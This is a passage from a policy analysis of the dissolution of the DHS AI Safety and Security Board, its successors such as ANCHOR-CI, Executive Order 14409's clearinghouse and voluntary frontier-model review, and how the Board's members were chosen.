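The January dismissals cannot have been aimed at the Board, because they covered every DHS committee, including those on fishing safety and towing vessels. The March decision was more selective. Peters's table, which lists 35 committees and the authority behind each, helps show how.

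- Congress had created 20 of them, and DHS abolished none of these.
- The table attributes ten to DHS's own authority. DHS abolished five and spared the other five.
- Presidents had created four: the AI board, the CSRB and two committees that advise on telecommunications and infrastructure. DHS abolished only the AI board.
- The last, a science and technology committee, has a category of its own. DHS abolished it.

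The eighth body that DHS closed, a programme for exchanges between government and private analysts, is not in the table.

The likely explanation is that Trump had revoked the order behind the AI board on his first day but left the orders behind the other three presidential committees in place. Noem could hardly have abolished a committee that a president's order still required. The revocation did not end the Board by itself, but it meant that by March the Board was as easy to close as any committee that a previous secretary had set up.

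Noem chose to close the AI board. She still wanted some outside advice and kept other committees that she could have closed. One was the Homeland Security Advisory Council, a general group of advisers whose members Huffman had also dismissed. DHS appointed new members and scheduled a meeting for 30 June 2025 to introduce the council's new leaders, according to PolicyRisk's *Homeland Security Council Meets, and the Public Can Watch Online* (2025).

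It is unclear why she did not. Trump's rejection of Biden's AI policy, which had produced the Board, is a better explanation than dislike of the members, because they had already gone and she could have appointed others. But no official is on record as giving that reason, and the other seven bodies, which included advisers on tribal affairs and data privacy, had little to do with AI. This evidence suggests that the Board ended as part of a general clear-out, and that it was vulnerable because its founding order had been revoked.

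### The forum for sharing information

CIPAC, which DHS created in 2006, already did much of what Mayorkas had wanted from the Board as a forum for infrastructure companies, and on a far larger scale. According to CISA's archived *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC)*, each of the 16 sectors had one council of companies and trade associations, which chose its own members, and another of government agencies. CIPAC's exemption from FACA let the two sides meet in private.

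DHS closed the Board and CIPAC on the same day, in a single notice. Losing CIPAC mattered much more to infrastructure companies, because it had included companies from every sector for almost two decades.

Companies' partnerships with federal agencies soon deteriorated as a result, and several industry representatives said their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive. The oil and gas industry, for example, stopped passing on the findings of its cybersecurity working group, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a research institute.

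Some other channels between government and industry survived. In the CyberScoop opinion article *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*, a former CISA official mentions partnerships that CISA, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) run with companies. The former official argues that none of them replaced the sector councils, where industry and government had worked out how best to help infrastructure owners.

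DHS created a successor on 1 July 2026, almost 16 months after closing CIPAC. By then Markwayne Mullin had replaced Noem as secretary. The new system has the unwieldy name of Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows for four types of council, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*:

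- sector councils, much like the old ones;
- cross-sector councils, for threats that affect several sectors at once;
- industry councils, for industries that span sectors;
- regional councils.

ANCHOR-CI resembles the Board in its legal design. It rests on section 871, lasts for two years unless the secretary extends it, and is exempt from FACA for the same stated reason as the Board. CIPAC was also exempt, so CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* wrongly presents the exemption as a key difference between ANCHOR-CI and CIPAC.

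The larger change is that the director of CISA now approves members and can remove them. Under CIPAC, companies picked their own representatives. FDD thinks the change could let CISA bring people together faster in an emergency, but advises CISA to publish clear rules on eligibility, since companies share more when they trust the selection process.

Sources disagree about whether companies have regained their legal protection. FDD writes that ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's protections, while Smart Cities Dive reports that it lacks the liability protections that had let companies share information without worrying about regulators. The two may mean different protections, because FDD mainly describes the right to meet in private, which does not stop a regulator from acting on what a company discloses. Errol Weiss, the security chief of a group that healthcare organisations use to share warnings, said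 the government still had to deal with the legal risks that often keep companies quiet.

None of the four types of council is dedicated to AI. The former CISA official suggests AI threats as a possible subject for a cross-sector council, along with drones and dependence on foreign suppliers. Such a council would come close to the Board's second function. It probably wouldn't have the same range of members, though, because DHS described the councils as made up of infrastructure operators, officials and organisations directly responsible for security, which doesn't obviously include civil rights groups.

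In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House proposed a more specialised forum, an AI information-sharing centre led by DHS, through which the infrastructure sectors would warn one another about threats to AI security. It is unclear whether the centre had opened by late 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

The Board's other function was to advise on using AI safely in infrastructure. Agencies continued to write such advice themselves, as CISA and its foreign partners did in December 2025. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which deals with many of the same dangers as section 4.3 of Biden's order. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), he acted partly because of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software.

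Some of the order's tasks are similar to those in Biden's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The table compares the two orders on the subjects closest to the Board's work. Its right-hand column is based on the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
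|---|---|---|
| Information about the most powerful models | Developers must report training plans, security measures and test results | Developers may give the government early access |
| Which models | At first, chiefly those trained with more than 10^26 operations | Those above a threshold of cyber capability, which agencies set through classified tests |
| Software flaws | A pilot project to find and fix them in government software | A clearinghouse for government and industry |
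| Infrastructure companies | Safety guidelines, with steps to make some of them mandatory | Access to defensive tools, including advanced models where appropriate |
| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | DHS evaluates how AI could be misused | Not covered |
| Outside advice to DHS | The Board | No advisory committee |

The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. This fairly describes the two orders as a whole, but it fits the Board less well, since Biden had asked it mainly for advice on security. That advice would have been useful to the officials who carried out Trump's order. The new order has no equivalent provisions on civil rights, which Board members had stressed.

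#### The clearinghouse

Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 30 days to set up the clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that chose to take part. It addresses duplicate and unsorted reports of software flaws, a problem that is new in scale. For example, several companies might use AI to scan the same pump-control software, which hundreds of water utilities run. They may find the same flaw within days and send the manufacturer separate reports, mixed in with dozens about trivial flaws. A clearinghouse can divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patch.

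The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, 12 days after the deadline. It had already begun to collect and rank flaws from many industries, according to the White House (2026). It could not order companies to repair their software. The administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit in with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

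Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in helping organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Funding was also in doubt. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order relied on existing funds and that the Treasury's 2027 budget request did not specifically include money for the clearinghouse.

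Gold Eagle deals with actual flaws in products, which the Board never could, but its scope is much narrower. For example, it offers no help to a utility whose forecasting model fails in a heatwave.

#### The voluntary process for frontier models

Trump also told officials to design a process, within 60 days, through which developers could show their most capable models to the government before release. It has four steps:

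1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the NSA decides, on the basis of classified tests of the model's ability in cyber operations.
3. If the model counts, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, with the aim of letting defenders of infrastructure prepare before attackers have similar tools.

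Government testers may therefore learn far more about a model than the Board's members could have demanded. But developers can refuse to take part, and Trump ruled out reading these provisions as creating a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warned of gaps if major developers did not take part, the definition was too narrow or the review was too short to find the dangers. The Brennan Center reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, but Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would hold back innovation.

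The administration used compulsion as well as voluntary cooperation. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. A company that declines the voluntary review may therefore still face government action. The Brennan Center saw the suspension as a sign that officials might also intervene before finishing their own tests.

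Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, broadly welcomed the order, which took up several of their own recommendations. In Rosen and O’Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, they and their colleagues also identify what the process could miss:

- models that could help to make biological or other weapons, or speed up AI research without human help, but are not exceptional at hacking;
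- models that a company uses internally and never plans to release;
- assessments by independent testers, for whom the order provides no role.

The Framework had covered two of these subjects, biological dangers and independent assessments. Its advice was voluntary too, and it provided neither access to models nor government testers, so its wider scope mattered less in practice than the comparison suggests.

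It is unclear whether the agencies met the 1 August 2026 deadline for the tests and the voluntary process, or which developers have used the process.

### CISA's reduced role

Much of this work depends on CISA, which manages the ANCHOR-CI councils and has a part in almost every infrastructure task in the order. The Brennan Center wrote in June 2026 that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by about a third and had proposed to cut its budget by a further $700 million. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, said that CISA would normally help officials understand how threats were changing but now lacked "the bench strength", according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026).

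The deadlines added to the strain. In IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026), Lisa Perdelwitz, an adviser at the security research firm, doubted that CISA still had the capacity to build programmes that were "operationally effective rather than simply administratively complete". For example, CISA can create a council by publishing a notice, but the council is useful only if somebody calls the meetings and answers the companies' questions.

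### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that deals with nearly the same range of groups as the Board did. It will work with infrastructure providers, AI companies, public-interest organisations, consumers and religious groups, according to The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026). Trump chose the name because he had just told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in most documents.

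The resemblance is limited because the task force is meant to consult these groups, not include them as members. Its leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three senior officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, who report to Trump and his chief of staff. The members of Mayorkas's board had no power either, but they met as a group and could argue with one another in front of him.

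AI companies still had direct access to the president. Days before the announcement, Trump met their leaders at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement on safety controls for advanced AI. Former Board members Jensen Huang and Dario Amodei signed it, as did Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, whose companies Mayorkas had left off the Board. The Board's corporate members therefore probably lost less from its closure than its civil society members did.

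DHS had no public role in the new task force. CISA was absent when Trump announced the group, as Geller reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026), and was still missing from public discussion of it a month later. Experts warned that without CISA the task force could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026).

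## What did the choice of members say about whose expertise counted?

Most members were chosen because they ran an organisation that would have to act on the Board's advice. Mayorkas also chose a few people who could speak for those AI might harm, and a few mainly for their knowledge of AI. The Board had no specialists in catastrophic risk, but it also lacked most other kinds of technical specialist. In the month the members were announced, the Commerce Department gave a leading researcher on catastrophic risk a senior job testing AI models.

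### Three grounds for a seat

An official may want someone on a committee because they know the subject, control an organisation that has to act, or have standing to speak for people the decisions affect.

Suppose an airline uses AI to decide which aircraft need repairs. An engineer who has tested such systems knows which faults they tend to miss. The airline's chief executive may never have tested one, but can order a second inspection of every aircraft. The head of a passengers' group has neither that knowledge nor that authority, but can tell the airline what risks its customers would refuse to accept.

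Each also has a weakness as an adviser. The engineer cannot make the airline do anything, the chief executive would have to pay for the extra inspections, and the passengers may never have chosen the person who speaks for them.

The table sorts the 22 members by what seems to be the main ground for each seat.

| Main ground | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Control of an organisation | The 13 company heads; Moore and Harrell | 15 |
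| Standing to speak for others | Givens, Hewitt, Wiley | 3 |
| Knowledge of the subject | Chowdhury, Li, Turner Lee | 3 |
| Hard to place | Prabhakar | 1 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Amodei has done AI research himself, and Moore and Harrell had standing as well as control because voters elected them. But even if Amodei and Prabhakar moved to the knowledge row, 14 members would still be on the board mainly because of what they ran.

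Biden had asked only for knowledge, in the form of "AI experts". Not all the members fit that description, but DHS called them all experts. Its announcement, reprinted by SecurityInfoWatch, said Mayorkas had "selected these experts", a group that included the heads of an airline and an oil company. The members' legal status as representatives suited the other two grounds for choosing them much better.

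### Was the Board an epistemic community?

Political scientists have a name for a group whose influence comes from knowledge. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, defined an "epistemic community" as a "network of professionals with recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain", whose knowledge policymakers accept as authoritative. Its members share four things:

- values that give them a reason to act;
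- beliefs about what causes the problem, and therefore about which policies would work;
- standards for judging whether a claim is valid;
- a policy goal to which they apply their skills.

One of Haas's examples is the group of scientists who pressed governments to protect the ozone layer. He argues that officials turn to such groups when they face a complicated problem they do not understand, often after a shock. The release of ChatGPT was arguably such a shock. Officials still make the final choice, but the experts can influence it by narrowing the list of options that officials think will work.

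Haas distinguishes epistemic communities from professions and interest groups. Members of a profession may share methods and causal beliefs without wanting the same policies. Economists as a whole are a profession, for example, while Keynesians could form an epistemic community. Members of an interest group share aims but have no agreed account of causes. By Haas's test, members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if evidence undermined their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, he treats whale scientists as an epistemic community, and whaling industry managers and environmental campaigners as interest groups.

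The Board as a whole does not fit his definition. Its members shared a task only because DHS gave them one, and they did not agree on what could go wrong. Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024), a repost of an Ars Technica article, noted that they might not even mean the same technology. Bastian talked about predicting turbulence, which has little in common with the language models that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The members also had no common standard of proof. A civil rights lawyer might look for unequal outcomes between groups of customers, while a software company might rely on its own product tests.

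Haas's test gives the same result. Members sat on the Board to represent their organisations, so if research had shown that an airline's AI was unsafe, the airline's chief executive would have had more reason to attend the next meeting.

The choice of members affects how much weight the Board's agreement deserves. If specialists who share methods reach the same conclusion, that is some evidence that it is correct. Support for a document from an oil company, a chip maker and a civil rights group shows mainly that each found it acceptable. That is useful to know about voluntary advice, but it is weaker evidence that the advice would prevent an accident.

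Individual members could still have belonged to an epistemic community outside the Board. Three groups of specialists were relevant to the Board's work: people who test models for dangerous capabilities, people who measure discrimination by algorithms, and engineers who secure industrial control systems. Amodei was close to the first group and Chowdhury belonged to the second, but no member came from the third.

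Haas's concept of epistemic communities can also make some kinds of knowledge look less serious than they are. Cross (2013) observes in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most research on the concept has focused narrowly on groups of scientists. Haas allowed for members from any discipline or profession with a strong claim to knowledge that society values, so a lawyer with twenty years of experience in discrimination cases can qualify as easily as a computer scientist.

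### People who could carry out the advice

The simplest explanation for the membership is that Mayorkas wanted people who could put the Board's advice into practice, since DHS could not force most companies to follow it. A committee of specialists might have written better advice, but chief executives might not have read it. Chief executives can commit their companies to act, which outside engineers cannot do, and can ask their own engineers for any technical knowledge they lack.

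Mayorkas's comments support this explanation. On the day of the announcement, he said the Board would write practical guidelines and was not "a board focused on theory", according to The Stack. After the first meeting, he said the Board was distinguished by its focus on critical infrastructure and its concern with the "practical application of AI", GovCIO reported.

The explanation shows why he chose so many chief executives, but it accounts less well for which ones he chose. By that reasoning, the head of a bank, a hospital group or a water company had a better claim to a seat than the head of Adobe, although the reach of the cloud providers and AI developers justifies some of the ten technology seats. It also does not explain why he chose civil rights leaders, who could not carry out most of the advice themselves.

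A chief executive's support also does not guarantee action. Goldman (2024), in *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI*, cited a Politico report from the same week about Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models. Altman had agreed in 2023 to share OpenAI's models with the British government, but OpenAI had not yet let the institute test any before release. The Board's members lost their seats so soon after the Framework appeared that Mayorkas's main reason for choosing them remains untested.

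### Industry advising on its own oversight

Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, called the list of members "hilarious" and wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". She objected especially to OpenAI's seat, according to Creative Collaboration.

The companies on the Board had a lot of money at stake. Goldman noted that Google had spent $12 billion on capital investment in one quarter, nearly twice as much as a year earlier, largely on servers and data centres for AI. Infrastructure companies are also valuable customers. The Stack wrote that it was "hard to imagine" businesses with billions invested in AI recommending substantial limits on its use.

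None of this requires bad faith. An executive who believes in a product will tend to favour safety standards that the product already meets. He or she may sincerely think that stricter ones are impractical, and somebody else on the committee needs enough technical knowledge to disagree. On the Board, only Li and Chowdhury had a background in developing or testing AI and did not represent a company. The Stack named several people and organisations that could have strengthened this group:

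- Gebru herself;
- Margaret Mitchell, another former Google researcher, who by then worked at the open-source AI company Hugging Face;
- the Allen Institute, which argues that AI needs far more open research.

Mayorkas told the *Wall Street Journal* that he was not worried. Goldman quoted him as saying that the executives "understand the mission of this board" and that it was "not a mission that is about business development". His reply addresses an accusation that they would use the Board to find customers, but not Gebru's concern that companies would influence the rules for their own products.

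Goldman accepted that a board on AI in infrastructure needs to hear from the companies that will supply the AI. DHS could have done this without giving them seats, by inviting Altman or Nadella to give evidence to a committee of independent specialists, who would then have written the recommendations. But the companies might have felt less committed to the result.

Gebru's comparison overstates the board's power, which was purely advisory. The companies also didn't all want the same thing. Delta, for example, buys AI from others, so it would gain from strict duties on suppliers.

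Gebru was right that the Board had a built-in conflict of interest, but it is unknown whether the conflict changed any of its advice. The Framework has no thresholds or deadlines, but either executives who wanted to protect their companies or cautious officials who had no power to impose anything stricter could have written it that way.

### Civil rights as part of safety

Civil rights groups often have to argue that their concerns belong in a technical discussion. They seem to have won that argument at the Board's first meeting, after which Mayorkas called the civil rights implications of AI "part and parcel of safety".

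If civil rights are part of safety, engineers need to know about discrimination. The Record notes that the people who build AI systems often are not from minority groups and do not include people from those groups when testing products. For example, if a power company tests an automated phone line for reporting blackouts only on its own staff, it may not notice that the system misunderstands certain accents. Callers with those accents would wait longer for repairs. Someone who has studied past discrimination would be more likely to suggest testing the system with a wider range of speakers.

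The Framework suggests the same, since its recommendations on civil rights cover more groups than its recommendations on catastrophic risk. Wiley's statement in the DHS announcement contained two grounds for her having a seat on the board. She offered knowledge, in the form of a "civil rights perspective" on infrastructure, and she claimed standing to speak for those affected by referring to harm to "our communities of color".

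Mayorkas made this remark after he had chosen the members, so it shows how he received their views but not why he invited them. He may also have needed little persuading, because in March 2024, before the Board existed, DHS had promised in its plan for AI to protect privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

The choice of members may also have had a political motive. Haas writes that officials sometimes consult experts to justify a policy they already want, and can share the blame with them if it fails. DHS uses AI in immigration and at the border, where civil rights groups are among its likely critics. Including these groups on the Board could have made the department's AI policy look more acceptable. There is no evidence that Mayorkas had this motive, but the list of members doesn't rule it out.

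Government did not settle on the broad meaning of safety. In December 2025, CISA and its foreign partners limited the word to physical safety in their guidance on AI in industrial systems. Haas argues that experts secure lasting influence when they gain positions inside government agencies. The civil rights leaders had only committee seats, which the next administration could quickly take away.

Mayorkas did not have to choose between expertise in civil rights and expertise in catastrophic risk, because he had 13 unused seats. People in the two fields were often rivals in 2024. VentureBeat described critics who thought that fear of a future catastrophe was distracting people from present problems such as bias and misinformation. At least one of the Board's civil liberties advocates, Givens, also saw value in testing advanced models. When staff cuts threatened the Commerce Department's AI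 Safety Institute in February 2025, Givens said that closing it "would undermine efforts to make sure that AI tools are safe and effective", according to Fortune (2025).

### Was knowledge of catastrophic risk passed over?

Someone worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably have been disappointed by the list. Researchers were already developing tests for some of the dangers that Biden's order described, and the Board had room for a full-time specialist, but it included none.

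Specialists are particularly valuable when a danger has no precedent. Power companies can learn from past blackouts, but there has been no loss of control over AI to learn from. Nuclear weapons raised a similar problem during the Cold War. According to *The emergence of cooperation* (Adler, 1992), without a nuclear war to study, leaders based their expectations partly on theories and models developed by an American epistemic community, which also played a key role in creating a shared international understanding of arms control. By this reasoning, a board that was not "focused on theory" excluded the kind of knowledge most relevant to a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

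The Board's mandate partly weakens this argument, because these specialists were not a priority for a secretary who needed advice on power and water. But it does not explain why none of them had a seat, since a large AI-assisted cyberattack could be both an infrastructure failure and a catastrophe.

The lack of other technical specialists is more revealing. Mayorkas overlooked even experts on industrial security, whom the mandate called for most directly, so he need not have been especially hostile to the others he overlooked. He seems to have assumed that members could get technical knowledge from their staff.

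Mayorkas did not exclude people for being concerned about catastrophe, either. He appointed Altman and Amodei, who had both signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. But they were only a partial substitute for independent specialists. A university researcher could have told Mayorkas that OpenAI's or Anthropic's safety tests were too weak, which the heads of those companies had little reason to do.

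The Framework also covers the subject, advising developers to test for dangerous capabilities, so the Board did not need a full-time specialist to come up with the basic idea. A specialist would have been more useful for setting the thresholds that the Framework lacks.

### The AI Safety Institute's appointments

The government did draw on these specialists elsewhere. On 16 April 2024, ten days before DHS announced the Board, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at NIST's AI Safety Institute (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

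Christiano was one of the best-known researchers in the field. He had led work at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and helped pioneer training models on people's judgements of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started a project, which later became the organisation METR, to test other companies' models. SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported that he had once put the chance of AI development ending in doom at 50 per cent.

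His new job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for capabilities that could threaten national security, and to advise on reducing the risks. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave this description in its full press release of the same title.

In March, VentureBeat, citing at least two anonymous sources, reported that NIST staff had threatened to resign over the appointment. The staff feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would damage the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and many of its members regard an AI catastrophe as a leading danger.

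Divyansh Kaushik, of the Federation of American Scientists, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for some of the tasks in Biden's order, such as those on chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But he understood why NIST scientists, who were used to careful measurement, might be uneasy about testing for "hypothetical risks from general purpose models".

Haas's concept helps explain this dispute. Researchers on catastrophic risk shared many values, causal beliefs and policy goals, but not all other scientists accepted their standards of evidence, so the researchers' expertise was only partly "recognized". Raimondo accepted their expertise and made the appointment. Mayorkas may have had doubts like those of the NIST staff, but there is no evidence that he did.

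Christiano was the only specialist of his kind among the seven institute leaders listed in the announcement. The other six included Rob Reich, a political scientist and an associate director of the Stanford institute that Li co-directed. Reich's job was to bring in the views of civil society. The institute thus also combined technical testing with outside opinion, but Christiano, its head of testing, was a specialist and a government employee.

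DHS also looked for technical knowledge mainly by hiring. It was recruiting 50 AI specialists in 2024 and had received more than 4,000 applications by the time it announced the Board. The Stack hoped these recruits would counterbalance the companies' advice. The two departments' choices suggest that the government hired people for their knowledge and chose Board members for what they controlled or whom they represented.

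This division makes sense for catastrophic risk, because someone who tests models every day can find out more than an adviser who attends four meetings a year. It is the best reply to the charge that the government passed over such knowledge. But DHS wanted its recruits for many other tasks, including work on fentanyl smuggling and immigration services, so Mayorkas could not rely on them to fill the gap on the Board.

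Employees are also less independent than outside advisers. A university researcher who criticises an administration can lose a seat on an advisory board, but not their salary. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, the institute's successor, were reporting informally to the White House, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

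### The presidential council of 2026

President Trump made a similar choice two years later for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of outside advisers that each new president appoints. He named the first 13 members of his council on 25 March 2026, and all came from business except John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

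The table compares that list, from the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026), with the Board's.

| | DHS Board, April 2024 | PCAST, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI in critical infrastructure | Science and technology in general |
| Members announced | 22 | 13, plus two co-chairs |
| Company heads, founders and investors | 13 | 12 |
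| Members from universities | 1 | 1 |
| Members from civil rights groups, other non-profits and think tanks | 5 | None |
| Some notable absences | Meta, X | OpenAI, Microsoft, Elon Musk |

Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of Advanced Micro Devices appear on both lists. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Su had also served on Biden's version of the council.

Earlier councils had very different memberships. Taylor reports that of the 15 people who served in Trump's first term, eight were university scientists and only two were chief executives. Companies usually sent their heads of research. The pattern was similar under Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden. In 2021 Biden's White House advertised the council members' knowledge of subjects from astrophysics to social science.

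The Biden administration filled its general science council with researchers and its AI infrastructure board with executives. This supports the idea that Mayorkas chose members to suit what he wanted the Board to do, and makes a general lack of respect for technical knowledge a less likely explanation.

The two administrations also had different aims for AI. Biden emphasised managing its risks, including risks to civil rights. David Sacks, a co-chair of Trump's council, said its recommendations would help to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Yet both administrations appointed heads of large technology companies, so an executive's seat on such a body is poor evidence of whether a government wants strict or loose rules. Officials with either aim may want to hear from, and be seen with, the people who control the technology.

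The other seats show the change of policy more clearly. None of PCAST's first 13 members represents a civil rights organisation, and none has experience in social or behavioural science, according to COSSA's *Trump Announces New Members to PCAST*. The favoured companies also changed. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Mayorkas had left off the Board, gained a seat, as did Marc Andreessen, whose investment firm had republished an attack on the Board for favouring closed AI models. Goldman (2026) noted in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Altman and Microsoft's executives were missing.

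Biden asked Mayorkas for AI experts, and Trump's order of January 2025 called for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as quoted in AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). In both cases the legal wording was loose enough for the person in charge to appoint mostly business leaders.

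The comparison has limits. PCAST advises on subjects far from AI, which is why its members include the heads of a nuclear power company and a fusion company. The 13 names were also only a first group, since the council can have up to 24 members and the White House promised further appointments. According to Ars Technica's *Trump staffs science and technology panel with non-scientists* (2026), nine places were still vacant, enough to change the balance if they all went to researchers.

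### Records that would give better answers

The list of 22 members shows who joined the board, but not how Mayorkas chose them. He may have invited a researcher on catastrophic risk who declined, considered several and rejected them, or never thought of the subject.

The membership list also does not show who did the work. The chief executive of a large company is unlikely to have personally written comments on a draft. An Anthropic employee who specialised in dangerous capabilities, or a lobbyist for another company, could have contributed more to the Framework than most members did. If so, the knowledge behind the Board's advice differed considerably from what the members' job titles suggest.

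Several kinds of record, if they exist, would help:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| DHS lists of candidates, with officials' comments | Whether anyone considered specialists in catastrophic risk or industrial security, and why they left them out |
| Invitations and replies | Who declined a seat |
| Papers of the DHS office that judged whether the membership was balanced | Which kinds of knowledge officials thought the Board needed |
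| Drafts of the Framework, with comments | Who proposed the tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether companies had stricter advice removed |
| Attendance lists and minutes | Whether chief executives came themselves, and who raised which concerns |

Because the Board was exempt from FACA, DHS did not have to publish any of these. People can still request them under the Freedom of Information Act, though the law lets agencies withhold certain internal deliberations and confidential business information. Former members could also describe what happened.

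The invitations and the drafts would be the most useful documents. If three researchers on catastrophic risk had turned down a seat, it would be wrong to say that Mayorkas passed over their field. If a draft had set a limit on dangerous capabilities and a developer had persuaded DHS to delete it, Gebru's criticism would be much stronger.
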